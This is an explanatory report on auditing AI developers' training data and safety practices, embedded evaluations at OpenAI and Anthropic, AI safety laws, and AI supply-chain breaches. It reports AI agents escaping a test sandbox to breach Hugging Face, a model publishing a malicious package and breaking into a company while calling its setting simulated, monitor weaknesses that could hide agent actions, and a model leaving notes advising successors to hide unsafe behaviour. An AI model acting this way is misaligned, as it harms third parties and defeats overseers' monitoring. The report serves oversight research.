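In a parallel case in California, authors' representatives agreed to inspect the data in a secure room at OpenAI's office, on a computer with no internet connection. They had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and leave their phones outside. In both cases the searchers could use their findings in court but could not publish confidential material.

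An inspection can also cover only what the company has kept. OpenAI deleted two datasets of books from Library Genesis in 2022, before these lawsuits began. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand over internal messages about why it had deleted the datasets. The messages may explain what happened to the data, but nobody can search the deleted copies for a particular book.

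Court evidence is limited to what the parties are arguing about. The newspaper had reason to look for its own articles, but not for poisoned documents or dangerous virology papers. Litigation is also slow, and few authors could afford it alone. But unlike the people who write the developer's summary, the people searching have a strong incentive to find whatever the developer left out.

### Workload, trade secrets and the risk of being sued

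Developers cite technical complexity and say they can't trace every source precisely, according to Génération-NT's *Les géants de l'IA défient l'Europe en cachant leurs données d'entraînement*. Blankvoort and colleagues reply that if small teams of researchers and open-source developers can publish a good summary, well-funded companies can too.

The comparison is a little unfair, because some small developers have less to describe. Bielik's developers, for example, started from a Mistral model, and the Commission's rules require them to cover only the data they added. But some of what is missing from the big companies' summaries would take very little work to provide. A company that downloaded Common Crawl should know which version it downloaded, and a company that runs a crawler knows the crawler's name. NVIDIA's B grade for the Nemotron models suggests that size is not what keeps other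 big companies from publishing better summaries.

The example of small open developers is a much weaker answer to the objection about trade secrets, because many of them publish their data anyway and lose nothing by describing it. Commercial developers compete partly on how they select and clean data, and they fear that a detailed account would help rivals copy their methods. The EU form already allows for this by not requiring the exact mix of sources. It does require developers to list the most heavily crawled domains, which could give competitors some useful hints, though probably fewer than the mix would.

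Courts don't always accept that information about training data is commercially sensitive. When authors sued Meta over pirated books, the company asked to keep parts of its internal discussions sealed. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the request was designed to avoid bad publicity, not to protect information competitors could use.

The risk of being sued probably explains more of the vagueness than either of the other objections. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to be secretive, and Anthropic's settlement shows how much a detailed record can cost a developer. This is a weak justification for withholding the information, because the European Commission states that the summary exists partly to help rights holders enforce their rights. But auditors should take the risk into account when they read a summary, because a developer has most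 reason to be vague about the data most likely to get it into trouble. A summary that doesn't mention pirated books is therefore poor evidence that the developer used none.

Confidential access could address much of the concern about trade secrets, as the inspections at OpenAI show, and some proposed laws would require outside audits on similar terms. It would do less to ease the fear of lawsuits, unless the rules also settled whether an auditor who finds pirated books must tell their authors.

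## Independent oversight of AI developers: the arguments and the first assessments

A confidential audit lets outsiders read records that a developer leaves out of its public summary and publish a conclusion without revealing the records. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues argued that such audits should become routine at the leading AI companies. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside assessors work on their premises, on quite different terms.

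### Why published information is not enough

Developers of frontier models mostly check their own work. They pick the tests, decide when to stop testing and choose which results to publish, and a bad result can delay a product they have spent heavily on. Brundage and colleagues point out that self-checking has a poor record in other industries. OpenAI has described outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation".

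Requiring companies to publish more would help only up to a point, because some important facts should stay confidential. For example, an exact description of the filter that removes papers on dangerous viruses would help people get such papers past it. Other facts mean little to readers without technical training. An auditor can examine both kinds of fact in private.

Readers also can't tell from published test results what the company held back. If a developer runs 20 safety tests and publishes only the 12 with reassuring results, all 12 figures may be accurate, but readers can't find out about the other eight. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders seldom learn the exact conditions of a test, so they can't judge whether the results would hold in ordinary use.

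Even a complete set of results can mislead someone who hasn't seen the training data. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down may have learned to accept shutdown in general, or its developer may have trained it to pass that particular test. Steidley argues that only the training data and logs can show which.

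Until recently, outside testers usually saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because companies use new models internally long before the public does. A misaligned model might, for instance, poison the data that the company uses to train its successor. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the developer with access to its systems, records and staff.

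Many of the people who make these arguments have a professional interest in them. Contributors to the paper by Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI developers, although the paper notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it. The point about withheld tests holds regardless of who makes it. The broader claim that audits would make AI safer is harder to establish because it relies on experience in other industries and few outsiders have yet audited an AI company in this depth.

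### Four levels of assurance

A company can truthfully announce an "independent audit" whether the auditor spent a week questioning a chatbot or a year reading internal records. To distinguish such audits, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is, so auditors working at AAL-4 could conclude with great confidence that a developer's safeguards don't work.

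At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their findings mostly concern one particular system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. Brundage and colleagues think the most advanced developers should aim to reach this level soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would materially change their conclusions.

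These definitions cover safety and security in general. The table shows what they might mean for one claim, that a developer removed all papers on dangerous viruses from its data before training.

| Level | Feasible now? | How an auditor might test the claim | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Yes | Read the developer's account of its filter and check samples that the developer supplies | The samples come from a different version of the data |
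| AAL-2 | Within reach | Query the full dataset, compare it with the training logs and interview the engineers | The developer conceals a later training stage that used the papers |
| AAL-3 | No | Also rerun parts of the training and check the declared runs against chip records | A well-prepared developer falsifies several records consistently |
| AAL-4 | No | Account for all the developer's chips and everything they trained on | The filter missed some papers and nobody noticed |

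The levels above AAL-2 mostly add tests of completeness. Choi and colleagues' proof of training data can still miss small additions, and methods that account for every chip are further from use. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for research and trials so that the two highest levels are ready when someone needs them.

They also want audit reports to state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and those conclusions to lapse when the assumptions stop being true. If an auditor approves a dataset in March and the developer fine-tunes the model on new examples in April, the approval no longer covers everything the model learned from. An automatic check could compare the hash of the current dataset with that of the approved one and flag the change the same day.

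### Trade secrets and security

AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The worry is especially reasonable for training data because, while nobody can memorise a model's weights, an evaluator could easily remember which sources a company uses, in what proportions, and which turned out to be useless.

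Companies already run this kind of risk when they open their records to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest protections similar to those used in such cases. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarise anything too sensitive even for them, but the auditors would then need a way to check that the summary omitted nothing important.

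Secrecy can also be an argument for using an auditor. A developer that says its training didn't encourage deception may be unable to prove this publicly without disclosing how it trains. Apollo Research proposes that an independent party review the sensitive material and report only whether the claim is true.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluator may also need to keep secrets from the developer, such as its test questions, which could otherwise end up in the training data. An evaluator who works on the developer's computers, as embedded teams do, can't easily prevent this.

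Giving auditors deep access also creates new ways into a company's systems. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) favour evaluations that go beyond querying a model from outside, but they treat the security of remote access as a separate problem, with threats to both the developer and the evaluator. For an audit of training data, the developer can reduce the danger by giving the auditor read-only access, so that an attacker who took over the auditor's account could steal data but not poison it.

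### Money, checklists and the shortage of auditors

An auditor whose income comes from the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the AI industry, in either direction. They call for urgent exploration of payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies, but don't present a finished plan.

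Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should assess an AI company while doing other significant business with it, and Accenture seems to fail that test.

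Nonprofits that cover the cost of their own assessments avoid this conflict, but they need funding from somebody else. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" One answer would be for a public body to collect a levy from developers and distribute it to assessors. This would break the link between a particular verdict and a particular payment, though developers might still lobby over the size of the levy.

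Audits can also become a formality. If a developer knows that the auditor will ask for a data policy, it can write one, and the auditor can confirm that the policy exists without checking whether the developer follows it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors set their own criteria, protect those criteria from gaming and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that supervises the accountants of listed companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. Such a body might catch an auditor who never opened the dataset, but it would struggle to detect an examination that was done but poorly designed.

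The shortage of auditors is a harder problem, because more demand will not quickly produce more people who understand how frontier models are trained. METR alone has investigated a security incident at OpenAI, is investigating others at Anthropic and has embedded assessments at both. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations form consortia to pool their skills. Growth will probably conflict with quality for some years, because large accounting firms can supply staff much faster than they can train them for this work.

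The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, says that outside assessments are a useful complement to internal safety work but cannot replace it. Internal teams know their systems far better, while outsiders bring independence, specialist knowledge and a fresh view. The Forum considers outside assessments most valuable for models approaching dangerous capabilities, or for safeguards that nobody has tried before.

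Apollo Research also concedes that no outsider can match a developer's knowledge of its own training runs, but argues that spotting models that scheme against their developers takes a different skill, one that isn't central to building products. An outside group can develop that skill and apply it at several companies, if they give it access. The two positions are compatible, since nobody in this debate proposes abolishing internal teams. The two sides disagree more about what should happen when internal and outside teams reach different conclusions, and about who gets to publish.

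### The terms before embedded assessments

In October 2025, METR (2025) published a review of experiments in which OpenAI had fine-tuned its gpt-oss-120b model, before releasing the weights, to find out whether a malicious user could make it dangerous. METR made 17 recommendations about the method, but OpenAI's guidelines kept the scope of the review narrow. METR disclosed at the top of the review that a non-disclosure agreement required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. Readers therefore could not rule out that OpenAI had blocked some criticism.

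METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, also examined the summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing *The New York Times*, says that OpenAI dictated the terms of this audit and supplied data from only one week of the operation. An auditor with so little data could misjudge the extent of the operation, even if its account of that week was accurate.

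From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also tried a closer arrangement at OpenAI. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Someone accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

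The results came out on 22 October and are among the first published findings from an embedded assessment. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Even so, two people found faults in three weeks, which is decent evidence that insiders miss things. But the pilot covered monitoring rather than training data, so it doesn't show how well outsiders would assess a dataset.

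By then both companies had promised more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Ten days later OpenAI said outsiders would be able to assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

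### Apollo Research at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the one most relevant to training data. Six of Apollo's staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating subversion, which means attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, under control. They will examine four claims:

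- training did not give models an incentive to subvert control
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about training concerns effect, as earlier sections used the term. For example, a model in reinforcement learning might have to fix a bug while a monitor blocks certain shortcuts. If it switches off the monitor, takes a shortcut and passes the tests, a careless grader gives it full marks, and the model becomes more likely to switch off monitors. This can happen without anyone at the developer intending it. OpenAI has published a related finding that, during training, its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving notes advising later versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

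According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, along with records of reinforcement learning runs that include the rewards and any recorded reasoning. It can also query versions of the models saved partway through training. Apollo could compare the rewards for subversive and honest attempts at the same task. If the subversive attempts scored higher, training was reinforcing them. Apollo could then query versions saved earlier and later in training to see whether the behaviour had become more common.

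The size of the team limits how rare a behaviour it can study by reading. If all six people spent four months of eight-hour days reading attempts, at five minutes each, they would get through about 46,000. If subversion occurred in one attempt in 10,000, a random sample of that size would almost certainly include some cases, but only about four or five, too few to establish whether the grader tended to reward them. At one in 100,000, the chance of finding even one case falls to 37 per cent. AI tools can search far more of the logs, but any such search produces false alarms.

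OpenAI has considerable control over what Apollo sees. The two sides must agree on which claims, models and periods the work covers. OpenAI may withhold information for technical reasons or to protect security or its intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unflattering. It also chooses which employees may talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. Someone has to decide which datasets count as "relevant", and a behaviour may come from one that nobody thought to include.

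Apollo plans to publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims. It describes the publication terms in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence for its conclusions, but Apollo may explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that the team had changed a grader halfway through a run, Apollo would have to find the change in the logs or wait for OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could still report the refusal.

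Apollo's right to describe the limits of its assessment is probably the most valuable part of the agreement for readers. If Apollo wrote "we could not assess this claim, because OpenAI did not show us the earlier training stages", readers would learn much more than they would from a favourable report that omitted the gap.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December, before Apollo had published any findings, its head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained about its access. Meinke said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That part is reinforcement learning.

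OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that, by Chen's account, evaluators have access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, its transcripts, its monitors and staff, and Apollo can ask for more. Chen was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

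Without such a request, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has blocked anything or has only started with less than Apollo wanted. But Meinke's point about scope affects what Apollo can conclude, whoever is right about the negotiations. A model enters reinforcement learning with habits from pretraining and fine-tuning, and some of its training text may come from earlier models. If Apollo studies one stage of one model's training and finds that the graders never rewarded subversion, it can clear that stage but not training in general.

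Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, went further in a memo, calling the access insufficient for what Apollo is supposed to verify. It predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. An inconclusive report would be awkward for OpenAI, which has presented the assessments as evidence of openness, but it would be more honest than a report that found no problems after examining only part of the record.

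### METR at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's study at OpenAI is narrower in a different way, because it concerns misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample attempts from training and testing, saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run, and it decides what to investigate within those limits. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement, quoted by thezvi, that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and that this study covers less. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a wider assessment of its monitoring, but the two have not yet settled its scope.

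METR has much broader access at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

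Training data is not on that list of exceptions, and Anthropic says evaluators need to see how it trained its models. But if a company trains on conversations with its users, the exception for customer data may prevent evaluators from inspecting that part of the training set.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot at OpenAI, where the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions.

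| | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training material | Relevant datasets, code, saved models and reinforcement learning records | Samples of attempts, saved models and monitoring records from one run | Internal tools and systems close to those of Anthropic's risk staff |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI and Apollo agree on claims, models and periods | OpenAI and METR agree on the run, and METR sets priorities within it | METR can assess risks, incidents and safety practices |
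| Publication | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Apollo may explain their effect | OpenAI says assessors may publish their findings | Anthropic may require redactions in set categories, and METR may criticise them |

METR is the only organisation in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier scheme for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers therefore need to know the evaluator's tier to judge an "independent evaluation of Anthropic".

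The funding is harder to establish. Tom's Guide reports that the nonprofits with which Anthropic was discussing pilots would use their own funding. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it accepts free access and computing credits. Infobae describes Apollo as hired by OpenAI but does not give the financial terms. OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power that Apollo needs.

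OpenAI's other two assessors have more limited roles. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and says it has less access than an employee. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, a role that Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, but OpenAI's interest in buying it raises some doubt about its suitability as an independent auditor.

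Anthropic compares METR's role with that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, because bank examiners work in whole teams and follow processes established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, and he expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with new documents. Team size may matter less than the fact that Anthropic and OpenAI take part voluntarily, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

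### The dismissed researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

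OpenAI rejected that account. In a reply quoted by Formosa Deportiva, it said it was "committed to embedding external assessors" and was finalising contracts with them. The agreements of 16 November followed.

All three researchers then criticised those agreements for making it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni described watching outside auditors, during the week of the dismissals, negotiate for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. Balesni had asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, and nobody had a good answer.

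Readers can check the dismissed employees' criticism of the agreements by comparing the terms with the promise, even though people who have just lost their jobs may judge their former employer harshly and outsiders can't verify why OpenAI dismissed them. The assessors can't use the company's internal messaging system, and they can talk only to approved staff, a limit ordinary employees don't face. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI describes this as a first phase and says deeper assessments will follow, so the gap between the terms and the promise may narrow.

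The dismissals could weaken an assessment even if fully justified. Much of the advantage of working inside a company comes from casual conversation, such as when an engineer mentions a dataset that appears in no document. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Clear written rules on what staff may share, and protection for those who follow them, would help evaluators more than some extra computing power.

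### Pledges and laws

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to receive the reports.

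Under the accord, outsiders are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could do this without opening a dataset. The accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose both. It also sets no minimum for access or publication, and OpenAI and Anthropic can each cite it in support of very different arrangements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord.

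The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Europe already has firmer rules for companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose the most serious risks, signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the independent tests if the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Because so few evaluators are available, the second exception could apply often. The commitment covers tests of the model rather than audits of its training data.

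California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill before the US Congress dated 23 July 2026, would make audits compulsory. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that vary with the size of the developer, including independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. An independent organisation would have to judge whether a company's safety measures reduce catastrophic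 risk to an acceptable level. The bill would also replace differing state rules with national standards.

Under one proposal, the government would license competing audit organisations and could revoke a licence if an auditor's work proved poor. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this model, argues that such a system can adapt faster than a testing method written into law. If developers pick their own auditors, however, auditors may compete to be agreeable. The threat of losing a licence discourages this, but only if somebody discovers the bad audits. Fathom itself wants the government to have more power to make companies fix weaknesses early, instead of acting only when a catastrophe is imminent.

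OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Because the bill's standard is catastrophic risk, auditors would have reason to check for poisoned data or papers on dangerous viruses, but not for pirated books. An author or publisher would still have to go to court over pirated books.

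## How security failures in AI pipelines reach the organisations that use them

A hospital that puts a chatbot on its website usually pays one company for access to a model and may connect to it with free software from another. The model's developer has bought training examples from contractors and hired outside firms to test the model. This chain of data sources, contractors, software, storage, training runs and delivery is an AI pipeline. The hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses a model made by someone else. It has no contract with most of the companies in the chain, but their security failures can reach its systems.

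### What someone could alter or steal at each step

| Step | What someone could alter | What someone could steal | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages and datasets | Text and pictures that developers later collect | Little, since the data is public | Perhaps nobody, until a model misbehaves |
| Data contractors | Training examples, ratings and graders | Customers' datasets and plans | The contractor, or the public if the thief boasts |
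| Hosting platforms | Datasets and model files | Private files and users' passwords | The platform, or users who compare hashes |
| Software packages | Code that runs on every user's machine | Passwords and keys on those machines | Researchers who scan new releases |
| Training and testing systems | Training files, graders and saved models | Weights and source code | The developer or its testing firm |
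| Delivery to customers | Model files, standing instructions and answers | Customers' questions and documents | The supplier, or a deployer that monitors its traffic |
| The deployer's own systems | Documents and instructions that AI agents read | Anything the agents can open | The deployer |

Theft at one step often lets an attacker make alterations at the next. Programs use credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, to prove they have permission to do something. Someone who steals the credential for publishing a piece of software can release a malicious version under its maker's name, and that version can steal credentials from everyone who installs it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes attackers repeating this cycle for as long as it produces new credentials. PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the public repository from which most people install software written in Python.

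### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free gateway, a program that lets an application use models from many AI companies through a single connection. It often holds its users' keys for all those companies, which makes it attractive to thieves. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

The first attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM relied on. Attackers who had already compromised Trivy used it to steal a token, and on 24 March they uploaded two versions of LiteLLM that searched each machine for credentials and sent back what they found. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads before it quarantined the two versions. LiteLLM then replaced its release process.

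LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's timeline shows 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The longer figure fits the 119,000 downloads better. Users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so that many downloads in 40 minutes would mean people were installing the bad versions 1.75 times as fast as they normally install all versions together.

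The number of victims is even less certain. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives a similar total but describes it as reconstructed exposure rather than confirmed victims. An organisation can appear in such an archive even if nobody has used its stolen credentials.

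SOCRadar also found that 95 per cent of these 2,500 organisations were exposed during five days of collection before the malicious LiteLLM versions came out, so LiteLLM can't have been the original cause for them. Trivy is a more likely cause, since attackers had compromised it first. Exposure could have started with the LiteLLM packages at only about 125 organisations, far fewer than headlines about the attack suggest.

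The second attack succeeded because of a mistake on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a file containing the master key to an experimental system into a public code repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, which summarises the project's own analysis. On 10 October an attacker used the key to obtain a token that gave control over all of LiteLLM's code, and then stole tokens from two engineers.

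After March, LiteLLM allowed releases only from an account tied to one laptop. In the week of the attack, it relaxed this rule so that engineers could deliver fixes faster, and any two of them could start and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker used two stolen tokens, one to start a release and the other to approve it.

The security firm Wiz estimates that the malicious version of LiteLLM received about 49,000 downloads in under two hours. It ran whenever Python started, even if the application never used LiteLLM. Some evidence suggests that about four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to find out which AI models they gave access to, apparently to run AI services at the victims' expense.

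### Mercor and its customers' data

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data, and Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. Shortly after the March attack on LiteLLM, Mercor confirmed a related security incident. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) describes Mercor as the first organisation to officially acknowledge being a victim of the attack.

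Most other details of the breach are unconfirmed claims. The extortion group Lapsus$ said it had taken about 4 terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. It published samples that included internal messages and videos of contractors apparently talking to Mercor's AI systems. Fortune mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach compromised customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. Mercor hired outside investigators but did not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' or contractors' data, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. Meta reportedly suspended its work with the company indefinitely.

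The Mercor breach may also have helped a small group gain access to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected users. Tom's Hardware reports that the group got in partly by guessing where Anthropic had put the model online. Information from the breach about how Anthropic named its earlier models reportedly helped them guess. Records stolen from a data contractor can therefore be useful to an attacker who never touches the training data.

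### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for many developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could find and exploit software flaws. The research model was responsible for most of the breach. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate the models from the internet.

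The agents could still fetch software packages through an internal store called Artifactory. On 8 July they began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their test, including solutions, and found the credentials of 14 users in a public dataset there.

Next, an agent attacked Hugging Face through the company's own dataset-processing service. It published a dataset file that made the server reading it return private files from the server's disk, including credentials. Another specially made dataset then made a server run the agents' commands. The agents eventually ran code on 41 servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems. They moved from one server to several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*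 puts the whole campaign at about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days.

The confirmed harm includes theft of private code and data. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and copied rows from private datasets, then placed some of those rows in public datasets. They also changed the code in a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached Hugging Face's working systems.

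Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, partly with AI software that looks for unusual activity. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that its published software was clean. This is reassuring, but the company published the disclosure on 16 July, while it was still assessing whether the breach had affected customers' data.

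At that point, Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI realised they were its own on 20 July, after an alert about a different set of agents inside its network. It then stopped the tests, cut the research environment off from the package store and shut down the family of models involved. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission, and staff who investigated an alert on 27 June had decided that the test could continue. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

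The agents also attacked OpenAI's own software supply chain. They replaced a trusted test image (a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs) with one they controlled, so any system that requested the trusted image could have received the malicious one. OpenAI found no evidence that any other system had received it.

### A malicious package from a safety test

Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious software during a test of its hacking skills. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

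The model found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, registered an account and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into the database of a real security company. Anthropic notified the affected parties and has since set requirements for outside firms that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

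Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite plenty of evidence that they were real. Anthropic later tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the incident. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably catch this kind of behaviour. A monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because it classed the incident as harmless based on the model's statements that it was in a simulation.

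Only 15 systems installed the new package, far fewer than installed LiteLLM, and some of the 15 may have been scanners that install packages to inspect them. The number was small because people create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day and nobody had a reason to want this one. An attacker who takes over a popular package reaches its existing users immediately.

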